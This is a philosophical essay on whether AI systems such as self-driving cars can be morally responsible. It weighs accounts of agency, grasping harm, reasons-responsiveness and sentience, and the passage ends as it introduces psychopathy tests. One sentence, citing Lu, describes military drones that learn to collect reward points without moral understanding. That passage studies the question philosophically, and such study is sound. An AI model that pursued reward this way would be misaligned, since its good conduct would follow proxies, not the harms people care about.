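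Floridi and Sanders concede that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame software, so they separate accountability from responsibility. People deal with a harmful machine by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. Kenneth Himma, whose definition of a moral agent includes consciousness, rejects the separation. He argues in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* that accountability is central to the meaning of "moral agency", and that praise and censure are rational only towards beings that can have feelings such as pride and shame. The dispute is partly verbal, since both sides agree that blaming the software is pointless. Floridi and Sanders therefore support only the weakest form of substitution in agency, in which the machine is a moral agent but not a responsible one. Their definitions do not show that machines protect people as well as responsible agents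 would, or that anyone will answer to the victims.

John Sullins (2006) requires more of a moral agent in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*. The robot must be significantly autonomous from its programmers and operators, it must be impossible to explain its behaviour without ascribing to it some intention to do good or harm, and it must behave in a way that shows an understanding of its responsibility to others. His example is a robot that cares for patients. He counts it as a moral agent if nobody can make sense of what it does without supposing that it "believes" it has a duty to them. This belief may be only apparent, and the robot need not be conscious.

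This is substitution in agency, and a more serious version than Floridi and Sanders offer, because Sullins's robot has to act as if it had obligations to someone. The word "only" is a problem because a patient's relatives may find it impossible to explain the robot's attentiveness without talking about duty, while the engineer who trained it explains the same behaviour by its reward function. Sullins could require that even the engineer should need to mention duties, but few existing machines would meet that requirement, and it would be hard to say why the duties of any that did were merely apparent.

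An essay published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute examines a comparison between intelligent machines and trained service dogs, which Sullins considers but does not fully endorse. A blind man may thank his guide dog for stopping at the kerb, and the thanks seem to be more than a figure of speech. If the dog leads him into traffic, he will probably complain to the trainer. People seem more willing to give the dog a share of the credit than a share of the blame, and we miss this difference if we conclude that something is responsible because we praise it.

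### Responsibility as a social tool

Other writers ask what people would gain by calling a machine responsible, whatever its nature. In *Responsible Computers?*, Bernd Carsten Stahl (2006) treats responsibility as something people ascribe to one another to achieve social aims. Whether a computer can be responsible then depends on whether ascribing responsibility to it would serve those aims. Because a computer isn't a person, he calls any responsibility it had "quasi-responsibility".

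Stahl relies on the first step of the argument more than anyone else here. He replaces a metaphysical question with one that people could, in principle, answer by observation, namely whether ascribing quasi-responsibility to a computer works. It might not. If a hospital announces that its diagnostic software is quasi-responsible for a fatal error, it could then fix the software, but the announcement could equally give managers an excuse for buying something they had not tested. Stahl's proposal comes closest to substitution in accountability, but only if the ascription works, and he does not claim that the computer is an agent like a person.

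Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic and her colleagues assign some responsibility to machines without reducing anyone else's, so managers can't use the machine's share as an excuse. In *Sharing Moral Responsibility with Robots*, she and Daniel Persson (2008) describe responsibility as a way a society regulates itself. They are willing to call a system responsible for a task if it handles the task intelligently, learns from experience and makes its own decisions. In *Robots: Ethical by Design*, she and Baran Çürüklü (2012) describe such machines as having "functional responsibilities" within a network that also includes designers, producers, maintenance staff and users.

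Functional responsibility is role responsibility held by a machine. A car can be responsible for keeping its distance in the same sense that a night nurse is responsible for a ward. The word "functional" signals that nobody expects the car to be ashamed of neglecting its role, as the nurse can be. Dodig-Crnkovic and her colleagues support substitution in conduct for particular tasks, and a modest, graded form of substitution in agency. They reject the idea that programmed sensitivity could relieve people of answering for harm, because they rely on human duties, such as anticipating foreseeable failures, to keep the network safe.

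In *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), Daniel Tigard sets out to show how people can and cannot hold machines responsible. He thinks "Can a machine be responsible?" is too coarse a question. As Gogoshin explains, Tigard builds on the philosopher David Shoemaker's distinction between three kinds of responsibility. Attributability concerns an agent's character, answerability concerns its judgements, and accountability concerns its regard for other people. A person who lacks the capacity for one kind may still be responsible in another way, and Tigard extends this to machines.

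Passengers might call a car aggressive if it regularly follows other vehicles too closely. That would fairly describe a stable disposition, which is something like attributability. Answerability is harder to establish. An engineer can recover from the car's records why it chose a 12-metre gap, but the car cannot defend the choice or reconsider it when a passenger objects. Accountability, the kind of responsibility that matters most to someone the car has injured, seems impossible because the car has no attitude towards the driver in front, whether respect or contempt.

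Tigard admits that his mechanisms for holding machines responsible differ from the robust responsibility people ascribe to one another. He also notes that companies pay fines although nobody expects a company to feel the right sort of remorse. The comparison only partly helps him, because a fine works on a company through directors who dislike losing money, and a car has no equivalent. Penalties could still alter a learning system's behaviour, though he thinks they are less likely to succeed with an AI that has surpassed humans in general intelligence. He supports a partial substitution in agency. Because he aims to restore responsibility where machines seem to have removed it, he also comes close to supporting substitution in accountability, but the responsibility he restores is weaker than what the injured person has lost.

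The philosopher Christian List takes the comparison with companies further. In Gogoshin's summary, List holds that an entity is responsible if it can make moral judgements about its options and act on them, can get the information those judgements require, and has enough control to choose. A company can meet the first requirement through an ethics committee or a compliance department, so List sees no reason in principle why a machine couldn't meet it in some artificial way. Whether any machine does is, for him, an empirical question. His argument supports substitution in agency for possible machines, but a car programmed with protected categories is probably not one of them, because it never judges whether those categories are right.

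### What praise and blame train

Gogoshin argues most directly that a rule-following robot would be morally responsible. She follows Strawson in working out what a responsible agent is from how people hold one another responsible. Strawson thought people react to the good or ill will behind an action, but Gogoshin thinks their reactions are much cruder.

In one of Gogoshin's examples, a man has promised to help a friend move house but stays in a sports bar to finish watching a match. The friend finds out and resents him. The resentment gives the man new reasons to act, such as a reason to apologise, but it is not the reason he ignored, because breaking the promise would have been wrong even if the friend had never found out. The resentment attaches something unpleasant to breaking promises. If the man keeps his next promise, the friend cannot tell whether it is because promises matter or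 because he dislikes being resented. Gogoshin concludes that praise and blame directly shape only behaviour, and that in using them "we are programming one another".

She adds that people rarely ask why someone did the right thing. A man who helps an old woman with her shopping to impress his neighbours receives the same thanks as one who does it out of kindness. If these practices set the standard for responsible agency, an agent needs only the capacity to behave reliably according to moral norms, and robots with that capacity would qualify. Gogoshin therefore counts such robots as responsible and, if responsibility admits someone to the moral community, as members of it. She reserves a higher grade, moral autonomy, for agents moved by moral reasons themselves, and does not think robots have it.

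Gogoshin considers the objection that a robot cannot be hurt by resentment. She replies that human beings need that hurt because it is how they learn to comply, whereas a robot can comply by design. She also thinks that design does not rule out responsibility. She cites the philosopher Susan Wolf, who argued that someone whose character makes cruelty impossible still deserves praise for being kind.

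Wolf's example supports the argument less than it seems to. The kind person cannot be cruel because she cares about other people, and people praise her for caring. Being unable to be cruel does not merit praise by itself, since a cupboard is also unable to be cruel.

Gogoshin's description of blame also leaves out the familiar role of attitudes and intentions. Strawson observed that when someone treads on my hand, the pain may be the same whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but I resent only the contempt. People withdraw blame from a driver when they learn that his brakes failed, and blame him more when they learn that he hit someone on purpose. Gogoshin says that such inquiries come mostly after the first reaction and affect punishment more than appraisal. But they are still part of how people blame, so a method that takes its standard from what people do should include them.

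Her standard also has an awkward consequence. She holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity for responsible agency, even though everyone treats them as responsible. Her standard would then count a well-behaved car as responsible but not a habitual drunk driver. Gogoshin might accept this, since she would like to reduce or abolish blame based on desert and put more effort into reforming people. But that would be a large change to our existing practices, and she began by asking what those practices require.

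Gogoshin concedes that a robot cannot feel guilty, so nobody can really forgive it, and that blaming it would leave what she calls a "blame vacuum" and might turn it into a scapegoat. She replies that an agent can be blameworthy without being a suitable target for active blame, so a robot could be responsible even if it never made sense to blame it. She adds that people often get no satisfaction from blaming someone in the grip of addiction or mental illness. For such people, and for robots, she proposes "alternative accountability structures", social institutions that would make amends to victims and take responsibility for wrongdoers who cannot. She thus supports substitution in agency outright and assumes good conduct for the sake of argument, but she rejects substitution in accountability, since her institutions would be unnecessary if programmed sensitivity left nothing to answer for.

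### Keeping rules better than people do

MacIntosh is mainly interested in conduct. He argues that much of legal and moral life consists in disciplining oneself to follow rules, and that people are bad at this because they are biased, get tired, and take revenge. He imagines a government that wants to arm one side in a civil war but fears that the victors will use the weapons to oppress their old enemies. Autonomous weapons programmed by that government might win the war and then reject orders for reprisals. People would still write the rules, but they could do so without hurry and with colleagues checking for bias, and the machine would apply the rules under pressure without panicking.

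MacIntosh thinks the job is smaller than it looks because societies already divide it up. Legislators make laws, judges interpret them and the police make arrests, so nobody has to be competent at all of it. A machine would only need to fill one role as well as the fallible person who fills it now. Some roles are already nearly mechanical. He sees an official who scores refugees' applications against a checklist as a slow part in a machine that policy makers designed.

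Judging seems harder, since lawyers argue about what rules mean. MacIntosh answers with a thought experiment. A computer picks one of the rival interpretations in a case at random and then searches past decisions for statements that support it. If it finds none, it tries another interpretation. Readers who did not know about the random choice might find the judgement sound, and MacIntosh infers that machines could produce good enough law because "good enough is all that law ever is". But the losing party could reasonably complain that the reasons in the judgement did not lead the computer to its verdict, and that it would have defended the opposite verdict if the random choice had been different.

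MacIntosh concedes two limits to rule-keeping. The first is that anyone who understands law knows it is sometimes right to break it, so a machine that obeyed blindly would have misunderstood what law is. The second is that morality requires people to be moved by what others feel. He proposes a substitute for such feeling, which is the nearest thing in these writings to a specification for programmed sensitivity. The machine would be less disposed to pursue a goal the more likely doing so was to interfere with other agents' goals. He thinks engineers could build this without first working out how to give a machine feelings.

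As he states it, the disposition depends on how likely the interference is, not on how bad it would be. A delivery van that blocks a street will almost certainly make someone late for work, while a van that speeds past a school will probably hurt nobody. A machine with only this disposition would give higher priority to avoiding the blocked street. Engineers could fix this by weighting each goal by importance, but the weights would have to come from somebody who understands why a child's life matters more than punctuality. The machine would then rely on its designers' understanding, which may be perfectly acceptable in practice, provided that they have thought of the goals that turn out to matter.

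MacIntosh makes an exception for work such as palliative care, which a nurse does properly only with compassion. Elsewhere, he supports using programmed sensitivity in place of moral responsibility to guide a machine's conduct, more confidently than anyone else discussed here, but he does not think this makes the machine a moral agent. He argues that a machine without feelings has no stake in anything, and that "a fully moral and legal agent must care". He would hold the machine accountable in place of its manufacturers only if it could genuinely choose its own ends. Until then, he expects the ordinary rules about deputies to apply, as they do when a commander sends out a soldier. He therefore sees little danger of a gap in accountability, mainly because people already know how to answer for those they send, rather than because the machine is sensitive to harm.

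### The argument from other minds

Defenders of machine agency also argue, in support of all the versions above, that nobody can observe another person's understanding of harm. A driving examiner cannot check whether a candidate grasps what a collision would do to a pedestrian, so she passes him if he drives well. If behaviour is good enough evidence for people, they say, it seems arbitrary to demand more from machines.

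Mark Coeckelbergh applies this to responsibility. Gogoshin reports that Coeckelbergh regards agency and responsibility as "virtual" even among human beings, because people ascribe them according to how others appear, and that he recommends treating robots the same way. That amounts to substitution in agency, with appearance as the test. John Danaher's "ethical behaviourism" is a parallel claim about whether people can wrong a robot. He argues that if a robot consistently behaves like a being that suffers, people should give it the same moral status as such a being. His claim concerns machines as moral patients, so it does not directly support any of the three kinds of substitution, but his reasoning about evidence is the same.

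The reply is that behaviour is evidence of a capacity, and evidence can lose its value. A high thermometer reading is good evidence of a fever, but a doctor learns nothing from it if the patient has been holding the thermometer against a radiator. Similarly, behaviour that people would treat as a sign of understanding loses value as evidence when engineers train a system to produce it.

Suppose, for example, that an observer gives a 10% chance that an unfamiliar creature understands harm, and then sees it stop to help an injured stranger. She thinks a creature that understood harm would do this 90% of the time, and one that did not would do it 10% of the time. The behaviour is nine times as likely if the creature understands harm, so by Bayes' rule her estimate should rise from 10% to 50%. Now suppose that somebody has trained the creature to help injured strangers, so that it would do so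 95% of the time if it understood harm and 90% of the time if it did not. The same behaviour should now raise her estimate only to about 10.5%, because it is almost no evidence either way.

Defenders can object that parents train children too, as Gogoshin emphasises, and nobody concludes that well-brought-up adults understand nothing. The objection has some force. People do discount behaviour that looks rehearsed, such as an apology that a lawyer has drafted, but they have more evidence of understanding in other people than in machines. Each of us knows from our own case that a human being can learn manners and also come to see the point of them, and other people have similar bodies and upbringings. They also do considerate things that nobody taught them. A machine could provide this last kind of evidence by protecting people in situations unlike any in its training, and the evidence would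 be stronger the less its designers had prepared it for those situations.

Much of this is beside the point for someone who defends only substitution in conduct, because they want only good behaviour from the machine. But observers have to infer even the capacity to behave well, since they never see how a machine will act in every situation. If a car has stopped for pedestrians at ten thousand crossings, that is good evidence that it will stop at the next one, but much weaker evidence that it will stop for a man in the road carrying a sheet of plywood.

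## The argument that responsibility requires grasping harm

A driver who sees feet moving beneath a sheet of plywood brakes because someone is about to get hurt, whereas a self-driving car brakes only if its software detects a pedestrian. Some philosophers think this difference means that no one could fittingly blame the car, however few people it hits. They hold that a responsible agent must be able to grasp harm, which means understanding what makes an action bad for someone and treating that as a reason not to do it.

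### What there is to grasp

The most widely discussed definition of harm is comparative. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, defends a version in which an event harms someone overall if she would have been better off without it. Suppose a car knocks down a violinist and breaks her wrist. To find out whether the accident harmed her, we compare her life now, with its pain and cancelled concerts, to the life she would have had if the car had stopped in time.

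The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg described harm as a setback to someone's interests, meaning the components of a person's well-being, such as health or a livelihood. The accident harmed the violinist on this account too. But the two accounts can differ when an injury prevents something worse. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, discusses a man who takes a taxi to the airport. The driver carelessly hits another car, the passenger breaks his leg and misses his flight, and the plane crashes soon after take-off, killing everyone on board. Without the taxi accident he would have died, so on the comparative account it did not harm him overall, although it plainly set back his interest in having two working legs.

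Feinberg's definition also required the victim to be worse off than he would otherwise have been, so he replied that the passenger met this condition for a short time, between the taxi accident and the plane crash. Perry sees no good reason to limit the comparison to that interval. He prefers to ask whether any of the passenger's interests is in a worse state than before the accident. Defenders of the comparative account can also reply that Hanna's definition covers only overall harm, and that an event that does no overall harm can still be harmful in one respect, as breaking a leg surely is.

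On any of these views, harm depends on how someone's life goes, and a car designed to avoid collisions does not assess that. If the car blocks the exit of an ambulance station, a patient across town may die even though the car never touched anyone. The car would have made him worse off and set back his interest in staying alive, but a rule about keeping a distance from pedestrians does not cover him.

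Harm doesn't require a wrongdoer either. Feinberg's full definition required the act to be faulty, but Perry drops that requirement. Hanna cites the philosopher Ben Bradley, who says that a boulder that falls on someone on its own harms her just as much as one that somebody pushed.

Bradley has also called philosophers' attempts to explain the nature of harm "a mess" (quoted in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*). But grasping harm doesn't require a finished theory of it. A ten-year-old who has never heard of counterfactuals can see why a broken wrist is worse for a violinist than for a singer.

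### Five capacities

That ten-year-old has several capacities that usually develop together. She can label the broken wrist as an injury, predict that a car moving at that speed will cause one, and explain why it is bad for the violinist, who will be in pain and unable to work. She can also treat this as a reason against letting it happen, and feel concern about it.

Adults sometimes have or use one of these capacities without the others. An insurance clerk assigns codes to hundreds of neck injuries without thinking about the injuries themselves. A statistician can predict how many people will break a hip next winter without being able to say what a broken hip does to an old man who lives alone. A hired thug can explain exactly why broken fingers are bad for a violinist, and he targets her fingers for that reason. A surgeon at the end of a night shift may feel nothing for her patient and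 still check the dose twice because a mistake would hurt him.

The pedestrian-avoiding car can label, but it labels objects more than harms. "Pedestrian" describes the thing in the road, and the designers mark hitting it as bad by attaching a penalty or a rule to the label. The car also predicts collisions by estimating whether two paths will cross. Engineers could add a model that converts impact speed into the probability of a fracture, and the car would then predict injuries too. The car cannot explain why a fracture is bad for anyone, and nobody has good evidence that it feels concern.

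It is harder to say whether the car treats harm as a reason. Its braking depends on whether a person is there, which looks like a response to a reason, but Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, denies that it is one. She imagines a robot that offers to carry a woman's heavy shopping. She argues that the strain on the woman's arms is only an instruction for the robot, not a reason, because the robot does not want to relieve her and does not know what aching arms feel like.

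One way to tell whether an agent is acting on a reason or following an instruction is to change the facts. Suppose a neighbour shouts to a driver that two children are playing inside a cardboard box in the road. The driver steers around the box, because the reason for sparing children doesn't depend on what they look like. If the neighbour adds that the figure at the kerb is a shop-window dummy, the driver stops worrying about hitting it. A car that responds only to its categories would still treat the box as a box and the dummy as a pedestrian. Engineers could add a microphone and a rule about boxes, but the driver could work out what to do without such a rule.

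### The argument in premises

The argument can now be stated in four steps.

1. Blaming an agent for injuring someone presupposes that the agent could have responded to the reason it ignored.
2. The reason against injuring someone is what the injury is for that person.
3. A machine that tracks only a category, such as "pedestrian", cannot respond to that reason.
4. So nobody can fittingly blame such a machine for injuring someone.

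The argument concludes that programmed sensitivity cannot make a machine a morally responsible agent, but it leaves open whether the machine protects people well. Someone who accepts the argument can still prefer to cross the road in front of a self-driving car rather than a tired human driver.

### Responding to reasons

The claim that blame requires an ability to respond to reasons explains many ordinary excuses. Nobody blames a patient who hits a nurse during a seizure, because he could not have stopped his arm for any reason. A two-year-old who hits her brother can stop if somebody shouts, but she does not yet understand why she should.

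John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the best-known version of this idea in the 1990s. They call the process that leads to an action, such as ordinary deliberation, its mechanism. In their view, an agent is responsible for an action if the mechanism is the agent's own and is moderately responsive to reasons. This responsiveness combines receptivity, the ability to recognise reasons, with reactivity, the ability to act on them.

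Fischer and Ravizza require more receptivity than reactivity. To be receptive, an agent must recognise reasons in a pattern that other people can make sense of, and these must include some moral reasons. To be reactive, it is enough that the agent would act on a good reason to do otherwise in at least one possible situation. Suppose a man speeds past a school to catch a train. He knows that the children's safety matters more than his train, and he would slow down if he saw a police car. On this account he is responsible for speeding, even though he didn't slow down for the children. Slowing down for the police may not show that he could have slowed down for the children. But if it doesn't, many people who ignore moral reasons would have an excuse, and few of us would accept it from him.

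The car easily meets the reactivity test, because it changes its behaviour many times a second, but it falls short on receptivity. If a driver slowed down for children in red coats but not for children in blue ones, we would doubt that he recognised any reason to spare children. The car's behaviour around boxes, dummies and sheets of plywood follows a similar pattern. An engineer can explain the pattern by pointing to the training examples, but it makes little sense as a response to the fact that people can be hurt.

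But a careful driver may also fail to recognise the man behind the plywood, and that would not show that he is indifferent to people. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three parts. The agent must notice morally relevant features of a situation, recognise them as reasons, and be able to change its decision accordingly. In Semler's example, a man's quickest way home would injure a bystander. He might notice the bystander without seeing the injury as a reason to take the longer route, or he might know that injuring people is wrong but fail to notice that anyone is there. The careful driver and the car both have the second problem in the plywood case, but better cameras would not enable the car to recognise an injury as a reason.

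### Which reason counts

A motorist may avoid hitting people only to keep his insurance premium low. He may drive very safely, but his reasons have nothing to do with what an injury is like for a pedestrian. Véliz cites the philosopher Nomy Arpaly's principle that people deserve praise for doing right only when they act for the reasons that make the act right. By that principle, the motorist deserves no moral praise for driving safely.

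But if the motorist runs someone over, he may well deserve blame, and his victim will complain about what he did to her, not about the rise in his premium. Her complaint supports the second premise because it identifies the reason he ought to have responded to. The case also shows that blame depends on a capacity an agent may not be using, since we blame the motorist for not caring about pedestrians when he could have.

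Some moral theories explain the wrong differently. A follower of Kant might say that the motorist violated the woman's rights or treated her as an obstacle, and that this would be wrong even if she recovered completely. On this view, a responsible agent would need to grasp what a person is owed as well as what hurts her. The car does not meet this requirement either, because it has no concept of a right.

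### Knowing that and understanding why

The philosopher Alison Hills distinguishes a correct moral belief from moral understanding. Semler quotes the six abilities that Hills says understanding involves. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can reach the verdict from the reasons and supply the reasons when given the verdict. She can also do both in similar but not identical cases.

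Suppose an instructor tells a recruit never to shoot at an airman parachuting from a damaged plane. The recruit correctly believes him and always obeys. But he understands the rule only if he can see that the airman is helpless and out of the fight, and can work out for himself that the same applies to sailors swimming away from a sunken ship. A weapon with a category for parachutists could follow the rule just as reliably, but somebody would have to add a category for the sailors.

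Véliz raises the same problem about proxies. Suppose a programmer wants an algorithm to avoid making people suffer and has it avoid whatever makes them cry. It will then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccinations, but the algorithm will go wrong again when it meets a case nobody has written an exception for, because it is still following proxies. People also rely on proxies, as doctors do when they ask patients to rate their pain from one to ten. But a doctor can realise that a stoical farmer's "three" means more pain than the number suggests, because she knows what the number is supposed to measure.

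*Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu, 2026) applies a similar standard to machines. Lu does not count a car's avoidance of human-looking objects as evidence that the car intends to do right, because the behaviour comes from programmed rules. Lu also considers military drones that learn in simulated combat to avoid killing medics and reporters. These drones have become better at collecting reward points without reconsidering a moral view. Lu would say that a machine has an ethics of its own only if it works out moral principles, intends to follow them, and revises them when it finds them inconsistent.

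These examples support the third premise but also show how little it covers. Almost by definition, a machine that tracks *only* a category cannot respond to what lies behind the category. The argument does not rule out a machine that can do more, and deciding whether a particular machine can do so requires evidence about that machine. Lu also leaves open whether a machine that met all three requirements would be morally responsible, since responsibility might also require something else, such as consciousness.

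### The strong version: grasping harm takes feeling

Véliz argues that a moral agent must be sentient, meaning able to feel pleasure and pain. She uses the term "moral zombie" for something that behaves just like a moral agent but feels nothing. It gives to charity, keeps its promises and apologises when it steps on someone's foot, but on her view it is not a moral agent. Suppose a woman asks the zombie to get off her foot because it hurts. Véliz doubts that the zombie, if it has never felt pain, moves for that reason.

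Véliz supports this with a description of how people make moral decisions. They imagine what an act would do to others and remember how similar things felt, and the memory motivates them to act morally. Someone about to push a man down the stairs may flinch at the thought of the fall. Following David Hume, Véliz holds that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone to act morally. For a machine without feelings, "values" would be items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance. She concludes that James Moor's explicit ethical agents and his full ethical agents, which have consciousness, belong in one category, because nothing could identify moral problems and respond to them adequately without sentience.

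In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Kenneth Himma argues that moral agency requires consciousness because praise and censure make sense only towards beings that can feel pride or shame. His requirement concerns what an agent can feel after it acts, whereas Véliz's concerns what it must understand beforehand. A creature could meet one requirement and fail the other. Someone who remembers pain vividly but cannot feel shame would know what he was doing to his victim, though reproaching him might be pointless.

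Himma thinks consciousness is not enough for moral responsibility. He counts dogs as agents because they act in a way that a tree growing leaves does not, but he thinks responsibility also requires deliberating about reasons, which only people can do. A dog that yelps when someone steps on its paw knows what pain is like, but it cannot consider whether it should have bitten someone.

### The weak version: concepts and reasons without feeling

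Semler argues that a moral agent needs no consciousness. She agrees that it must act intentionally, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand them, which is much more than the car can do, but she denies that any of this requires feeling. Many beliefs, such as the belief that Switzerland is a country, involve no feeling. Someone can also want a marker pen to write on a whiteboard without any sensation of wanting. If wanting is a state that combines with beliefs to produce action, a machine could want other people to be well without feeling warmly towards them.

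Pain is a harder case, and Semler concedes that an agent without feelings would lack part of the concept, since it would not know what pain is like. It could still know that people try to escape pain, that pain changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. She thinks this is enough to know one's duties. She also points out that we judge it wrong to make an octopus suffer although we cannot imagine being an octopus, and that people who have never been refugees can understand why it matters that someone is a refugee.

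These examples show that we can understand a harm without having suffered that particular harm, but not that a being could understand harm without ever having suffered anything. Everyone who worries about octopuses has been in pain, and perhaps extends that knowledge to the octopus. Véliz can accept both examples because she requires only some experience of pleasure and pain. She says that people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. Semler recognises this gap, and admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness and that her claim is partly speculative. She replies that defenders of the strong version must still explain why a little first-hand experience makes the difference when it is so unlike most of the harms it is supposed to help us understand.

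The central question in the dispute is whether a being could learn entirely from others that pain is bad. A machine that had learned everything people have written about toothache could say when a toothache will get worse, why it ruins a wedding, and why a dentist shouldn't keep a patient waiting. Véliz would say that the machine knows what people say about toothache and what they do to stop it, but not what is bad about it. Semler would ask what moral mistake the machine will make as a result. If it will make none, the missing experience looks less important for conduct. But Véliz's point was about whether the machine acts for the right reason, and good conduct cannot establish that.

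Semler separately replies to Himma that a machine could deserve praise for doing the right thing for the right reason, even if there is no point in praising it because people praise partly to make someone happy and the machine cannot be happy. This seems correct about praise but less convincing about punishment, since a victim may want the offender to suffer for what it did, which is impossible if the machine cannot suffer.

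List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, reaches a similar position by starting from free will. He says a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternatives to choose from and controls what it does. Consciousness is not one of his conditions. A system controls what it does when its beliefs and goals make the difference to how it acts. For example, a man who raises his arm to vote yes controls that action because he would not have raised it without that intention, and would have raised it with the same intention in similar circumstances.

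List argues that alternatives belong to the level of description at which we explain people's choices by what they believe and want. At this less detailed level, the same beliefs and goals can be compatible with more than one action, so a machine can have alternatives even if it runs on a deterministic program and its exact state fixes its next one. He does not ascribe free will to every machine that seems to choose. A chess computer considers moves and picks the best, but we can explain it equally well as a device that turns one board position into the next, without mentioning choice. The same seems true of a car that brakes according to a simple distance formula. A car with a complicated learned planner might be a better candidate for free will.

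List thinks responsibility requires a capacity for moral thought as well as free will. He thinks great apes plausibly have free will in his sense, although non-human animals largely lack the capacity for moral thought. A car could therefore make real choices about when to overtake without being responsible for any of them.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that an AI system without feelings could in principle have a sense of justice and its own conception of a good life, the two capacities that the political philosopher John Rawls treated as sufficient for being a full member of society. They do not believe current systems have these capacities, and they expect future systems to have them only if engineers deliberately design for them.

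The pedestrian-avoiding car has neither feelings nor a concept of pain, so neither Véliz nor Semler would count it as responsible. The choice between the two versions matters only for later machines. The strong version would require engineers to create sentience and observers to detect it. On the weak version, they could look for abilities like those on Hills's list, which a machine can at least display.

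### People who feel little

Some people are born unable to feel physical pain, and their parents have to teach them to check themselves for burns. They can still learn that burning someone else is cruel. Critics say that if feeling were necessary for grasping harm, these people should understand it less well than everyone else, yet that it would be strange to excuse one of them for burning a friend.

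The strong version is compatible with this case. Véliz doesn't require experience of every kind of pain, and a woman who has never felt a burn has still been lonely, frightened or bored, so she knows what it is for something to feel bad. The case fits the weak version more easily, because the woman knows what burns do to people and can treat that as a reason not to cause them.

Critics also mention psychopaths, who often reason well but show little remorse or sympathy. Véliz replies that sentience is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient, and that moral emotions such as guilt may be necessary too. She adds that psychopaths who tolerate more pain also tend to be more callous, so their indifference to others may come partly from feeling less themselves. The correlation fits her view but does not establish it, since a third factor could dull both pain and sympathy. Semler uses the distinction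 between cognitive empathy (representing what another person feels) and affective empathy (feeling something of it oneself). She thinks psychopaths may be moral agents who understand well enough and behave badly, and suggests that if they are not agents, the cause may be a wider failure to govern themselves.

### People who enjoy harm

A sadist understands that torture hurts. He may predict his victim's reactions better than a kind person would and take more interest in them. Critics conclude that understanding harm cannot be what makes an agent responsible, because it leaves some people unmoved and makes others worse.

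But the argument is only that we cannot fittingly blame an agent that was unable to respond to the reason against harming. An agent that grasps harm may still behave badly. Most sadists seem able to respond to that reason. A man who torments prisoners may be gentle with his daughter because he doesn't want her to be hurt, which shows that he can treat someone's pain as a reason to stop. He is to blame because he had that capacity and did not use it for the prisoners.

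A harder case is a sadist who could never treat anyone's suffering as a reason against anything. On the definition used here, he lacks a full grasp of harm, however well he predicts and explains it. Some people will find this hard to accept, since his cruelty seems to make him more blameworthy. Fischer and Ravizza's account gives them some support, because an agent who recognises moral reasons needs very little capacity to act on reasons to count as responsible. But if he cannot even recognise suffering as a reason against causing it, we may start to regard him as dangerous in the way a rabid dog is, and lock him up without expecting him to understand why.

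The example of the sadist does weaken the separate claim that machines would be safer if they understood harm. A prisoner would be safer guarded by a machine that reliably followed a rule against torture than by a man who understood torture perfectly and enjoyed inflicting it.

### Whether a manufactured agent could ever be responsible

According to the objection from history, a machine might one day have every capacity described above but still would not be responsible. Hakli and Mäkelä argue in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) that robots cannot have the autonomy that responsibility requires, because they are products of engineering. They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele's view that an agent's autonomy depends partly on how it acquired its values.

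Suppose somebody secretly brainwashes a gentle nurse overnight. In the morning she values cruelty, fully understands what it does to people, and hurts a patient. She may now have the same capacities as a nurse who became cruel through years of her own choices, but most of us would blame the brainwasher and hesitate to blame her. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in a similar position to the brainwashed nurse. They add that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partly responsible either, for instance as members of a team with humans.

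List's remarks suggest a reply, though he is not answering them. He observes that nobody controls everything that shaped their personality and beliefs, and that a judge doesn't require such control before holding someone responsible for a breach of contract. If having causes outside one's control ruled out responsibility, everyone would be excused. Zárdai (2023), in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, similarly holds that manufactured machines could be responsible even if their behaviour were fully determined, provided that they had capacities very like ours. He thinks today's machines lack these capacities, and he assumes that any machine with them would also be conscious.

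Zárdai draws on a thought experiment by Harry Frankfurt. A man plans to shoot someone, and scientists have hidden a chip in his brain that will make him shoot if he changes his mind. He doesn't change his mind, so he shoots without the chip doing anything. He seems responsible although he could not have avoided shooting. The example helps answer the worry that a machine could not have done otherwise. It is a weaker reply to Hakli and Mäkelä, because the scientists never altered the man's wish to shoot, whereas a robot's makers may have given the robot its wish.

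A better reply is to compare the robot with a child. The brainwasher replaced values that the nurse already had, but a new robot, like a newborn, has no earlier values to replace. Parents try hard to shape their children's values, sometimes with a particular result in mind, and the children still grow up to be responsible. This may be partly because they come to examine what they were taught and sometimes reject it. Fischer and Ravizza similarly require the mechanism behind an action to be the agent's own. On their account, people come to own this mechanism partly by learning to see themselves as fair targets of other people's reactions.

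Hakli and Mäkelä seem right about a robot whose makers set its values and prevented it from revising them. Their conclusion is harder to accept for a machine that formed its values over years of dealing with people and could give up the ones its makers intended. Its makers would still have designed how it learned, but parents also choose their children's schools, and we do not usually excuse an adult's cruelty because his parents chose a bad school.

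## Tests from human and animal cases

If it is not fitting to blame an agent that cannot grasp harm, then a person who cannot grasp it should have an excuse, however well he knows the rules. If avoiding harm is enough, his understanding should not matter, only whether he responds to rules and correction. Some people and animals follow rules against hurting others with little idea of what is bad about it, while at least one fictional boy sees what is bad about it even though all his rules favor it. Our judgments about these cases are evidence for or against each argument.

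### Whether psychopaths know right from wrong

Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by callousness, lack of guilt and poor impulse control. Psychologists usually use a checklist developed by Robert Hare to diagnose it in prisoners. Many psychopaths can say which acts other people condemn, so researchers have tried to find out whether they also understand why.

The best-known test dates from the 1970s, when the psychologist Elliot Turiel began asking children whether misbehaviour such as hitting a classmate or wearing pyjamas to school would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Most children say that permission makes the pyjamas acceptable but not the hitting, because hitting hurts. Turiel called hitting a moral wrong and wearing pyjamas a conventional one.

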